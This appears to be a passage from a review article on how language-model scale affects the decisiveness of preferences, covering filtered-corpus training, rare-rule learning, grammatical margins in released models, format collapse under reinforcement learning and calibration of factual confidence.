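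The experiment isolated the number of parameters, but under conditions where extra parameters didn't help. Developers normally train a larger model on more text, and its loss falls. The weaker preference at 350M could come from overfitting that better training would remove. The largest models had a higher perplexity than the smallest on test sentences in the normal order (143.71 against 141.02) and a lower one on the swapped versions (152.90 against 155.17). A more informative repeat would use a filtered corpus big enough for loss to fall with model size, and check whether $\Delta$ on "these two dogs" still shrank.

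### Where an untaught preference comes from

Knowing the training text also lets researchers test explanations of the preference. One candidate is word association. Certain adjectives go with certain nouns ("fluffy" with "dogs"), whereas "these" goes with almost anything, so a learner might simply put the more closely associated word next to the noun. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld measured association by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a modifier $m$ and a noun $n$ occur together with how often they would by chance:

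$$\text{PMI}(m,n) = \log \frac{p(m,n)}{p(m)\,p(n)}$$

Across the corpus, average association was 3.24 for adjectives, 2.59 for numerals and 0.82 for demonstratives, as the explanation requires. But on individual phrases, association predicted the models' preferences barely better than chance, with agreement of 53.1%, 52.2% and 54.4% from the smallest size to the largest. The correlations with $\Delta$ were slightly negative.

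Simple frequency doesn't explain the preferences either. Demonstratives were the rarest modifiers, with about 124,000 occurrences against 4.2 million for adjectives, yet they were involved in the strongest preference. Numerals and adjectives sometimes follow their noun in the corpus ("step 5") and demonstratives never do, which might teach a model to keep demonstratives far from the noun. But that would also predict a strong preference for "these fluffy dogs", and that preference was the weakest. The filter also ignored "the", so phrases like "the two dogs" remained in the text, and a model could have extended their order to "these two dogs". This explanation has the same problem, because it would also predict a strong preference for "these fluffy dogs".

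In filtered-corpus training, researchers remove the direct evidence for a construction, retrain the model, and test how it handles that construction. Earlier experiments covered 15 grammatical phenomena and found that models could still learn them, presumably from indirect evidence. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for that evidence. For each training sentence, they estimated how much the model's margins on minimal pairs would change if the sentence were given slightly more weight. After setting aside the direct evidence, they retrained without the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

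Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. This held for all 15 phenomena and all five starting models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. For the five phenomena with enough direct evidence for the comparison, removing 60,000 sentences that contained the construction lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect evidence did. The influential sentences tended to share some of the construction's grammatical structure, and vocabulary mattered less. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) also reports that removing direct evidence had limited effects, which varied with the phenomenon and the type of network.

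These results are causal because the original and retrained models differ only in the sentences removed from the training data. But Dai and colleagues used only one model size, about 67 million parameters. Larger models may draw on different indirect evidence, which could change their margins on rules they have never seen. Nobody has yet run this experiment at different sizes to compare them.

### Rules that the text seldom shows

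Larger models look more promising when a rule appears in the training text, but only rarely. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model can fail to learn such a rule however long it trains, even if it has enough parameters to represent that rule alone.

Their argument starts from a simplified network that learns several tasks at once and has room for $N$ features, the internal quantities it computes from its input. Task $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the examples, and its $j$-th feature has importance $\lambda_{k,j}$. They prove that the best network keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility:

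$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Suppose one task supplies 95% of the examples and another 5%, and the $j$-th feature of each has importance $1/j^2$. The common task's first five features then have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only features of the common task, while one with room for five also learns the rare task's first feature.

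Training produces this result through interference between common and rare examples. Every batch of common examples changes the parameters, and in a small network these changes overwrite what the network learned from the last rare example. A larger network soon learns the common tasks, which then produce only weak updates, so what it learned from one rare example is still there when the next arrives.

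To see whether this happens in real language models, Huang and colleagues trained open OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted two artificial tasks into ordinary text, chosen so that they could not have appeared elsewhere in the training data. Each example consisted of two arbitrary tokens and a label, which depended on a hidden ordering of the tokens in one task and on a form of addition in the other. The frequency of these examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

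Larger models learned the tasks when examples were less frequent, and they also got held-out examples right, so they hadn't merely memorised the training ones. Bunching the same number of examples together with long gaps between the bunches made learning worse, which fits the idea that models forget between examples. In the 20M model, updates from ordinary text also opposed the task's updates, whereas in the 1B model the two were almost unrelated in direction.

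Huang and colleagues reported loss and accuracy, but not margins. Each example had only one right label, so a lower loss means the model put more probability on that label. Larger models were therefore rightly more decisive on rare rules without exceptions. The evidence is limited to two artificial tasks, and the researchers did not test models trained for much longer than usual.

A rare rule may also conflict with a more common pattern. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) followed a model of 11.5 million parameters as it learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she", although "he" is more common overall in the text. By step 925 of training on web text, the model got 94% of these cases right. By step 3,500 it got almost none right, even though the supporting examples were still in the data. The average of $\log P(\text{she}) - \log P(\text{he})$ crossed zero within 100 steps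 of the collapse in accuracy.

The same model trained on simple stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name, kept the rule and ended with an average margin of 3.68 nats in favour of "she". Li and Sreedhar then changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in the stories and left the rest of the text unchanged. Changing about 44% of the pronouns cut the margin to 0.27 nats, and changing all of them reversed it to 2.99 nats in favour of "he". But adding examples of the rule to the web text did not restore the rule.

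The test of size used Pythia, a public family of models with checkpoints saved throughout training. All five sizes tested, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, learned the pronoun rule early. The smallest model then lost it most completely, while the models with 410 million parameters or more showed no such collapse. In these models, size affected both the direction and the strength of the final preference.

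### Text that contradicts itself

When the text supports two answers equally, a model that has learned it well should be undecided. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models on mathematics problems with worked solutions, half of them right and half wrong. In some corpora the errors were random. In others they all followed one consistent false rule. Krestnikov then took the probability $c$ of the correct solution and the probabilities $w_i$ of all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total:

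$$s = \frac{c}{c + \sum_i w_i}$$

A model that matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50%, or very slightly more in some conditions with random errors.

| Share on the correct solution | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |

Over a sevenfold range of sizes, neither row has a trend. Against a consistent false rule the models had no preference for the truth, and against random errors they had a modest one that didn't grow. This is close to what the theory predicts for a 50/50 habit, where the ideal margin is zero at any size. (One false rule of a different kind, tested only in smaller models, did leave the correct answer slightly ahead.)

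Krestnikov also shows that a common test can overstate how strongly a model favours the correct solution. The test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of comparisons with random errors, although its share of the probability was 59.0%. If a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and splits the rest evenly among twelve possible errors, each error gets about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model doesn't favour it overall.

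Among the smallest models, the share rose from 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 59.0% at 86 million, but much of this apparent growth in preference comes from the larger model putting less probability on wrong answers that never appeared in training. When trained on a related corpus with no errors, a 3.5M model put only 64.1% of its probability on the correct solution, compared with 99.7% for an 86M model.

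An older experiment did find a preference that grew with size. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and employers. One set appeared in five texts written like newspaper articles and the other in five written like social media posts. The researchers fine-tuned pretrained Pythia models on these texts and checked which version of each fact the models then gave a higher probability in a short, plain sentence. Larger models gave the newspaper version the higher probability more often, reaching 77.3% of the time at 6.9 billion parameters.

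This score counts only directions, so it doesn't show whether the typical margin grew. The model family also mattered a lot, since Llama 2 scored 60.7% at a similar size. Li and colleagues suggest that models learn in pretraining which styles tend to agree with other text. As evidence, they reversed Llama 2's preference for newspapers over novels by adding texts that gave the novels' version of the facts nine times as much support. A larger model may have learned more about which styles are reliable, so its stronger preference may reflect earlier training that the experiment did not control.

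Later tests on released models don't show that larger models are generally better at weighing sources. These tests put the conflicting claims in the prompt rather than in the training data. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 assistants with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and most preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Repeating the social media claim once overturned the preference for government sources in every model. *The SMeL Test* (2025) reports that larger models within a series were not significantly better than smaller ones at relying on trustworthy sources.

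### The same reward at two sizes

Controlled training can also include reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters on the same mixture of mathematical text, which included worked solutions in three formats: short Python functions, a second style of code, and ordinary prose. They then trained both models by reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0, whatever the format.

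After reward training, the 150M model used Python functions almost exclusively and the 1B model used prose almost exclusively, even though prose had been the 1B model's least common format before reward training and Python its most accurate. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model was better able to learn to solve problems correctly in prose. When the training mixture left out the prose solutions and had more of the second code style, the 150M model again came to use Python functions, and the 1B model came to use the second code style.

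Correct answers earned the same reward in every format, so the theoretical optimum would have kept the base model's balance of formats. The collapse onto one format must therefore come from the training process, and which format dominates depends on model size and the data. Raising the penalty for diverging from the base model to ten times its usual setting preserved some prose in the 150M model's output.

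Both models ended with very low entropy over formats, but they settled on different formats. A measure of decisiveness alone would therefore not tell them apart. Someone using the small model to predict the large one would have correctly expected it to pick a single format, but would have expected the wrong one.

### How far the results reach

The largest model these researchers trained from scratch had 4 billion parameters, and leading models are at least hundreds of times larger. Trends measured at small sizes can't simply be extended that far. For example, the regression line for "these two dogs" reaches zero at about 1.1 billion parameters and gives an absurd $\Delta$ of −808 nats for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The pronoun results are another reason for caution, because someone who had tested only the smallest Pythia models would have concluded that language models learn the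 rule and then lose it.

Mechanisms found in small models may apply to larger ones better than measured rates of improvement with size do. If interference explains why small models miss rare rules, a much larger model should learn even rarer rules. Researchers could test this by inserting artificial tasks into a bigger training run, but they would need a developer willing to alter an expensive model's training data. Most evidence about larger models comes instead from testing models that companies have already released, often without disclosing the training text.

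## Grammatical preferences in released models

Researchers have measured grammatical preferences in released models with up to 72 billion parameters, 18 times the size of the largest model in the controlled experiments. Margins clearly grow with size for some rules and barely change for others. Most of these tests use base models, so post-training doesn't affect the comparison.

### Verbs that resist a construction

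English has two ways to describe a transfer, as in "She gave the flowers to the teacher" and "She gave the teacher the flowers". "Give" is common in both forms. But people say "She donated the paintings to the museum" and avoid "She donated the museum the paintings", although nobody tells them to avoid it. The theory of statistical preemption attributes this to competition from the first form, which people often hear with "donate". According to a rival theory, entrenchment, hearing a verb often in any construction is enough to make new uses of it sound wrong.

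*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* tests 14 base models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, on 80 verbs of transfer and communication. The researchers sorted the verbs by how often they take each of two grammatical forms in a large collection of British English. Strongly restricted verbs, such as "donate", take one form at least 80% of the time. Weakly restricted verbs, such as "ship", take one form 55% to 79% of the time, and freely alternating verbs, such as "give", take both about equally often.

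The researchers put each verb into five pairs of sentences and computed the surprisal of every word, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. They measured it in bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats. Their measure of preference is the difference in average surprisal per word between the unconventional form and the conventional one:

$$\Delta S = \bar{S}(\text{unconventional}) - \bar{S}(\text{conventional})$$

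| Average $\Delta S$ (bits per word) | GPT-2 124M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 12B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly restricted ("donate") | 1.53 | 1.47 | 2.34 | 2.41 | 2.69 |
| Weakly restricted ("ship") | 0.74 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| Freely alternating ("give") | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

Grammatical preferences are the clearest case of sharpening in released models. GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 differ in both training text and size, but the Pythia models all learned from the same text. In the six Pythia models tested, a tenfold increase in size adds about 0.5 bits per word for strongly restricted verbs and only 0.02 for freely alternating ones. The same pattern appears in two other constructions, one of which covers errors like "disappeared the rabbit".

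The bottom row of the table is flat partly because of how the researchers calculated it. Neither form of "give" is unconventional, so they used alphabetical order to decide which form to subtract from which. Preferences in opposite directions therefore cancel out in the average. In LLaMA-2 7B, the average for these verbs is 0.33 bits and the standard deviation is 0.51, so the model has sizeable preferences about some of them. If scale strengthened those preferences in both directions, the average wouldn't show it.

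A second comparison doesn't have this problem. The researchers chose 20 verbs with one dominant competing form and 20 without, matched for overall frequency. If entrenchment were the whole explanation, the difference should grow by similar amounts in both groups. From GPT-2 1.5B to LLaMA-2 70B, it grew from 1.82 to 2.58 bits for verbs with a dominant competitor, but only from 0.79 to 0.90 bits for the others. Sharpening therefore seems to depend on how one-sided the evidence is, not just on how often the verb occurs.

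The researchers also changed the evidence directly by fine-tuning GPT-2 124M on new sentences. Tripling the frequency of the conventional form raised the difference by 0.73 bits, and making the two forms equally common lowered it by 0.43 bits. This shows that evidence can strengthen a preference, but they tested only one model size.

### A power law for something else

The paper also reports that "preemption sensitivity" follows a power law in model size, with an exponent of 0.092. This might sound like a law for the margin, but it describes the correlation between $\Delta S$ and the choices people make between the two forms. The researchers took those choices from a collection of 50,000 human judgments and fitted

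$$r(N) = aN^b + c$$

to the correlations for the six Pythia models, which rise from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion. A correlation doesn't change if every margin doubles. So the trend shows that larger models rank the verbs more as people do, without showing that they are more decisive.

The fit is also doubtful. It has three adjustable parameters for six data points, so a good match would mean little. With a positive exponent, the curve should get steeper when plotted against the logarithm of size, but the correlations level off, rising by 0.09 between the two smallest models and 0.02 between the two largest. With an exponent of 0.092, the best curve of this form explains about 91% of the variation in the published correlations, while the paper reports an adjusted figure of 99.3%. A straight line against log size explains 94%, so the law is not a reliable basis for predicting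 larger models.

Some strong preferences also lack support from human judgments. LLaMA-2 7B had a difference of 1.82 bits for "cable", as in sending a telegram, although people split almost evenly between the two forms. The paper attributes this to the verb being old-fashioned and appearing mostly in one kind of text. For "guarantee", people chose one form 71% of the time, but the model's difference was only 0.34 bits.

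### Restrictions on invented words

A month later, *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) seemed to contradict these results, concluding that models do not preempt. The study tested adjectives such as "asleep" and "afraid", which people use after a verb ("the cat is asleep") but rarely before a noun ("the asleep cat"). Near-synonyms such as "sleeping" work in both places. In an earlier experiment, people extended this restriction to invented adjectives that begin with "a".

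Bonial and colleagues repeated the test with language models, using invented words such as "asneld" and "blelming". The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model put an a-adjective before the noun than it did a comparable adjective. A negative number means the model followed the restriction.

| | Real words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant version | −27.5 | −7.5 |
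| Qwen2.5 7B, assistant version | −67.5 | −7.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | −55.0 | −5.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | −35.0 | +12.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −72.5 | +10.0 |
| People | −58.0 | −26.0 |

Every model tested followed the restriction for real words. With invented words, the effect nearly vanished or reversed, and GPT-5.4, the most capable model tested, did no better than the small ones. Yet when asked, the models could sort the invented words into the right class almost perfectly. The comparison with people is rough because the models chose between two written options, while the people produced their own sentences.

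The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that models avoid unconventional uses of familiar words. They disagree about whether models extend this avoidance to new words of the same kind, which only Bonial and colleagues tested. A model could learn the restriction on "donate" from sentences containing that verb without learning anything that applies to an invented verb. In the controlled training on conversations with children, removing the competing form made the unconventional form less likely, which also casts doubt on preemption as the mechanism.

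Larger models did seem to do better on another test with invented words. Bonial and colleagues presented sentences in which a "glempkit" was clearly a container, followed by "Then he sipped the glempkit". A reader can make sense of this by taking "glempkit" to mean the container's contents, as in "drink the bottle". The alternative was a sentence about chipping a substance, which is harder to interpret. Two human annotators chose the container sentence 94% of the time, GPT-5.4 75% and GPT-4o mini 60%. When the researchers compared sentence probabilities instead, Qwen3 32B favoured the container sentence in 85% of cases and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B in 65%. These models differ in more than size, so the evidence for an effect of scale is only suggestive.

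### Broader tests with flat margins

The widely used benchmark BLiMP covers far more of grammar than verbs like "donate". Its 67 sets of minimal pairs test agreement, pronouns, questions and other constructions. Performance on BLiMP stops improving at a fairly small model size. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) report that the share of correct preferences rises from 65% in the 14M Pythia model to 82% in the 410M model, and remains at 82% in the models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters.

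Most BLiMP sentences use common words. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilds all 67 sets with words from three frequency ranges to test whether models' preferences depend on common words. Words in the rarest range occur roughly 16 to 160 times per billion words of English. In the table, $\Delta$ is again the signed difference in log-probability between the two sentences of a pair.

| Change from smaller to larger base model | Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | Gemma 4, E4B to 31B |
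|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, common words | 75.7% to 75.9% | 78.1% to 77.3% | 78.3% to 78.6% |
| Correct, rarest words | 73.9% to 74.5% | 77.5% to 75.7% | 76.4% to 76.0% |
| Average $\Delta$, common words (nats) | 2.34 to 2.36 | 2.95 to 2.81 | 2.83 to 2.86 |
| Average $\Delta$, rarest words (nats) | 2.12 to 2.28 | 3.05 to 2.71 | 2.74 to 2.62 |
| Correct when asked yes or no, all words | 79.5% to 82.7% | 81.7% to 85.9% | 52.9% to 81.1% |

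In the first four rows, a much larger model makes almost no difference. The larger model also isn't consistently better with rare words. In two of the three families, its accuracy dropped more than the smaller model's when going from common to rare words.

The models' preferences don't depend much on familiar combinations of words. White and Arase checked whether the word pairs in their sentences, such as a verb and its object, occur in a large collection of American English. The collection lacks 9% of the pairs in the original BLiMP and 86% of those in the rare-word version, but average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%.

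The losses were largest where a contrast depends on facts about a particular word. To prefer "Splicers weren't readjusted" to "Splicers weren't flounced", a model must have learned that "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. Agreement in number, which is visible in word endings, held up well and sometimes improved. In the sets where models got worse, people also had more trouble with rare words, so unclear test sentences may explain some of the decline.

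The pattern is different in the last row of the table, where White and Arase asked the models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The larger base model did better in every family. Part of this gain probably comes from the extra demands of prompting, which hold small models back more.

Post-training can have a larger effect than size. When scored by sentence probability, the assistant version of Gemma 4 31B got 58.9% of pairs right, compared with 77.4% for the base version. When asked directly, the assistant version got 88.3% right, compared with 81.1% for the base version. The other two assistants differed from their base versions by less than two points on sentence probability. An assistant's sentence probabilities may therefore be a poor guide to its answers about the same sentences.

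### English patterns in other languages

Scale might help more in languages that make up less of the training text. Nakai, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *I play of the cello*, looked at cases where English and another language express the same idea differently. French speakers say "Je joue du violoncelle", literally "I play of the cello". A model that carries the English pattern over into French would favour the unacceptable "Je joue le violoncelle". The researchers built 5,583 sentence pairs in seven languages and tested 39 models.

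They needed a score that would not penalise a sentence for being longer or containing rarer words. They therefore subtracted the log-probability that a sentence $s$ would have from word frequencies alone, $\log p_{\text{uni}}(s)$, and divided by its length $|s|$:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log p(s) - \log p_{\text{uni}}(s)}{|s|}$$

The preference is the score of the native sentence minus that of the sentence with the borrowed pattern.

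Model size had little association with the strength of this preference. How strongly native speakers favoured the native sentence was a better predictor, with standardised coefficients between 0.12 and 0.31 in the four model families analysed. But the analysis fitted straight lines, so it could have missed a non-monotonic trend.

Training text seems to matter more than size here. Models trained mainly on English preferred native patterns more reliably in English than in other languages, and models that focused on another language did relatively well in that language. In a separate Japanese test, models had more trouble rejecting patterns borrowed from English than those borrowed from five other languages. Different families of English-centred models also had very similar preferences, with rank correlations of about 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.36 to 0.64 between them and the other models.

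### When both orders are acceptable

Usage is the standard for word order in pairs such as "men and women", so a more decisive model isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues compared six open base or assistant models with usage in eight languages, testing 75 pairs of concepts in each language. They measured how often a model favoured the more common order and how much its probability for that order differed from the order's share in real text.

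| | Favoured the more common order | Average gap in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4B to 14B | 75.5% to 78.1% | 23.2 to 20.4 points |
| Llama, 3B to 8B | 74.8% to 78.7% | 22.7 to 19.3 points |
| Gemma 3, 4B to 12B | 73.2% to 73.1% | 24.1 to 23.6 points |

The larger Qwen and Llama models were somewhat closer to real usage than the smaller ones, in both the direction and the strength of their preferences. The larger Gemma model hardly differed from the smaller one overall, and in English it was worse on both measures. Even the best model's probabilities were off by 19 points on average. These averages don't show whether the models were too decisive or not decisive enough, so a smaller gap could come from either stronger or weaker preferences.

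The match was closest in Chinese, where most pairs have one order that writers almost always use. A model can do well on such pairs by putting nearly all its probability on that order. Pairs whose order varies are a harder test, because the model has to learn how often writers use each order.

Yang and colleagues also found that Qwen3 4B represents how strongly it prefers an order separately from which order it prefers. They fitted a linear formula to the model's activations to predict how lopsided each pair's usage was, whichever order was more common. A version that used only about 12 of the 2,560 values in one layer had a correlation of 0.52 with actual usage. Shifting the activations along the formula's direction let the researchers weaken the model's preference for "men and women" in several languages and its preference for the reverse order in Turkish. So the strength of a model's preference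 can change without changing which order it prefers.

### Grammatical differences inside the network

The flat results so far concern the probabilities that models assign to sentences. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked inside the network instead, in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They used a very simple probe. For each model, they averaged the final-layer activations of grammatical sentences ($\mu_1$) and ungrammatical ones ($\mu_0$) and took the difference:

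$$\theta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if $\theta^\top x$ is positive, where $x$ is the sentence's activations minus the overall average. Because the probe has so little capacity, it can succeed only if the model already separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences along $\theta$.

Li and Kim fitted the probe to example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on the 67 BLiMP sets. It did significantly better than chance on 13% of the sets in the smallest Pythia model and on 94% in Qwen3 14B. Model size was the best predictor of success. In a second experiment, they fitted the probe to one set and tested it on others, and size explained 59% of the variation between models.

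When Li and Kim used the probe to compare the two sentences in each pair, it did up to 13 percentage points worse than sentence probability in small models and up to 7 points better in large ones. When they fitted it to improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, its accuracy fell by at most 3 points in any model, so it wasn't simply detecting improbable sentences.

This is good evidence that larger models represent grammaticality more clearly, but it doesn't directly contradict the flat margins in *FreqBLiMP*. Many of the models that Li and Kim tested had fewer than 1 billion parameters, a range in which sentence probabilities also improve, and none had more than 14 billion. The models in *FreqBLiMP* range from about 4 billion to 72 billion. The probe results also count correct classifications, so they don't show how far apart grammatical and ungrammatical sentences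 are.

### Preferences that change during training

Anyone who compares finished models assumes that their preferences have settled. Bunzeck and Zarrieß checked this for grammar by testing six Pythia models at 19 points in training, ten of them in the first tenth. They plotted accuracy on each BLiMP set and classified the curves' shapes by eye, with the help of fitted polynomials.

About 46% of the curves rose quickly and then levelled off, the pattern many earlier studies had reported for averages over many rules. Another 4% were U-shaped, with accuracy falling before it recovered. Bunzeck and Zarrieß call about 22% of the curves ill-behaved, because accuracy declined or never settled. Averaging over all the rules hides these reversals, since one rule can improve while another gets worse.

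Larger models had smoother learning curves. In the model with 14 million parameters, nearly half the curves were S-shaped, with a long flat start and a sudden rise, and none had the common pattern of early gains followed by a plateau. In models with 160 million parameters or more, over half the curves followed that pattern and 15% to 20% were ill-behaved. Even the largest models still preferred the ungrammatical sentence in a few test sets, including some that test quantifiers.

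These curves show only how often a model prefers the right sentence. A fall in accuracy could mean that many margins shrank slightly and changed sign, or that the model came to prefer the wrong sentence by a wide margin. The timing of the measurement also matters, because the smallest Pythia model learned the pronoun rule and then lost it. Early in training, it would have looked much more like the larger Pythia models.

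### Does one explanation fit?

Much of this evidence fits the explanation that scale makes a model more decisive where its training text contains plenty of one-sided evidence, but has little effect elsewhere. The theory gives a reason to expect this, since a better model should keep widening its margin on a rule without exceptions but settle at a finite margin on a variable habit. Restricted verbs are the best example. Invented adjectives such as "asneld" also fit, because they don't appear in the training text. So does the word-order experiment, in which larger models were no more decisive about phrases they had never seen. The French cello example could also fit if a large amount of English text counts as evidence for the wrong pattern.

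The result in *FreqBLiMP* is the hardest to reconcile with this explanation. English text contains many sentences that follow agreement rules, yet a ninefold increase in the size of Llama 3.1 raised the average difference on common words by only 0.02 nats. The 8B model may already have learned nearly everything it can about these rules from the text. Or the larger model may be more decisive both when it is right and when it is wrong, so that the two changes cancel out in the signed average.

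In two of the three model families in *FreqBLiMP*, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when rare words replaced familiar ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the controlled experiments on rare tasks, where larger models learned rules that smaller ones missed. However, those experiments varied how often a rule appeared, whereas *FreqBLiMP* varies word frequency.

Writers use both forms with weakly restricted verbs, but the models' preference for one form grew by 72% from GPT-2 124M to LLaMA-2 70B, almost as much as the 76% for strongly restricted verbs. This could be an improvement if the small model's preference was too weak. If writers use a form 79% of the time, a model that matched their usage would prefer it by 1.9 bits over the whole sentence. The published figures can't show whether the larger models exceed this margin, because they are averages per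 word and the two versions of a sentence usually differ in length.

The "glempkit" sentences suggest that scale can also help when a model has no direct evidence about a word, as long as the context makes the word's meaning clear. The explanation would then have to include what a model can infer as well as what it has seen.

A better test would use the same family of models for all these rules and publish the margin for every sentence pair. Researchers could then plot correct preferences and mistakes separately and compare the trend for each rule with how often writers follow it. The Pythia models are well suited to this test at sizes up to 12 billion parameters because they were all trained on the same public text.

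## Confidence in factual answers

Researchers can look up facts such as where a cyclist was born, so they can compare a model's confidence in its factual answers with its accuracy. Larger models are usually more confident in these answers. They are also right more often, and a calibrated model has to become more confident as it learns more.

### Why more knowledge means more confidence

Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A small calibrated model assigns 100% to the correct option on 20 questions and 25% to each option on the other 80. Its average confidence in its chosen answers is 40%, and it gets about 40 right, the first 20 plus a quarter of the rest. A larger calibrated model assigns 100% to the correct option on 60 questions and 25% to each option on the other 40, so its average confidence is 70% and it gets about 70 right. The larger model is 30 points more confident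 on average, but neither model is overconfident.

Overconfidence is average confidence $\bar c$ minus the share of answers that are right, $a$, and it is zero for a calibrated model:

$$O = \bar c - a$$

Overconfidence grows with model size only if confidence rises by more than accuracy does. For example, if a small model has 85% confidence and 40% accuracy, it is overconfident by 45 points. If a larger model has 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, it is more confident but overconfident by only 20 points.

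Calibration error can fall with size just because larger models make fewer mistakes, even if their confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Expected calibration error is at least $O$, and it equals $O$ when a model is overconfident at every level of confidence. $O$ can't exceed $1 - a$, because confidence can't exceed 100%. A model that gets 40% of questions right could therefore be overconfident by as much as 60 points, but one that gets 90% right by at most 10.

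### Sampled answers

Nakkiran and colleagues had a theory that base models should be calibrated, and they tested it on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions: school mathematics problems, harder mathematics, trivia, and short factual questions chosen to be difficult for earlier OpenAI models. They measured a model's confidence by sampling 50 answers to a question and taking the share that gave the most common answer. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning before the answer (chain of thought). The different combinations came to more than 650 experiments.

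Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Developers often don't publish training details, so the researchers used accuracy as a proxy for scale, and found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error. So the more accurate base models also concentrated their samples on fewer answers, by about as much as their accuracy justified.

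Post-training often broke this pattern, usually by making models overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that uses pairs of better and worse responses. Size can't explain the difference, since all three versions are the same size.

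Chain of thought made base models underconfident on mathematics problems. The most common answer to a school problem was almost always right, but it often made up a fairly small share of the samples. If the most common answer has 60% of the samples and is right nearly every time, the model is underconfident by almost 40 percentage points. Assistants that reasoned before answering were also underconfident on the school problems, but they were overconfident on the harder ones.

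This fits the theory, which requires that a model can predict its own answer before it starts writing. Nakkiran and colleagues tested that requirement on five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of its final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers the add-on predicted well tended to be well calibrated.

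Among the overconfident combinations, calibration error had little relation to accuracy beyond the $1 - a$ bound. In these tests, calibration depended on how developers trained a model and whether it reasoned before answering, and size mattered little.

### Token probabilities

Researchers who read confidence from token probabilities have more often found that larger models are better calibrated. An early example is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). Nakkiran and colleagues cite it among several papers reporting that base models' calibration on multiple-choice questions can improve with scale, but found no such improvement for sampled answers.

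Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, used 7,731 facts, such as the country where a person died. For each fact, they wrote one statement per candidate answer ("Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", "Balach Marri died in Iran"), computed the log-probability of every statement, and applied softmax. They took the largest resulting probability as the model's confidence. Because they found this measure consistently overconfident, the last column of the table estimates average confidence as accuracy plus calibration error.

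| Smallest to largest model | Right | Calibration error | Average confidence (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT base models, 125M to 6.7B | 15.6% to 42.8% | 0.299 to 0.154 | 46% to 58% |
| Gemma 3 assistants, 270M to 12B | 15.5% to 53.9% | 0.395 to 0.193 | 55% to 73% |
| Qwen3.5 assistants, 0.8B to 9B | 21.6% to 51.0% | 0.247 to 0.114 | 46% to 62% |
| Llama 3 assistants, 1B to 8B | 37.6% to 62.2% | 0.170 to 0.086 | 55% to 71% |

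In all four families, the larger models were more confident but less overconfident. Between the smallest and largest OPT models, accuracy rose by 27 points and confidence by about 13. Kissling and colleagues find this worrying because it suggests that calibration improves mainly because accuracy rises, not because confidence follows correctness more closely.

The OPT models are base models, so their overconfidence seems to contradict the results for sampled answers. The results probably differ because Kissling and colleagues measured confidence over only a short list of candidate answers, whereas a model writing freely can spread its probability over any answer. In models with fewer than a billion parameters, calibration error fell as the researchers added wrong candidates to the list.

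Wording also mattered. When the researchers combined results from five wordings of each fact, the largest OPT model's error fell from 0.154 to 0.024. A model can be sure of different answers depending on the wording, which a test with only one wording can't detect.

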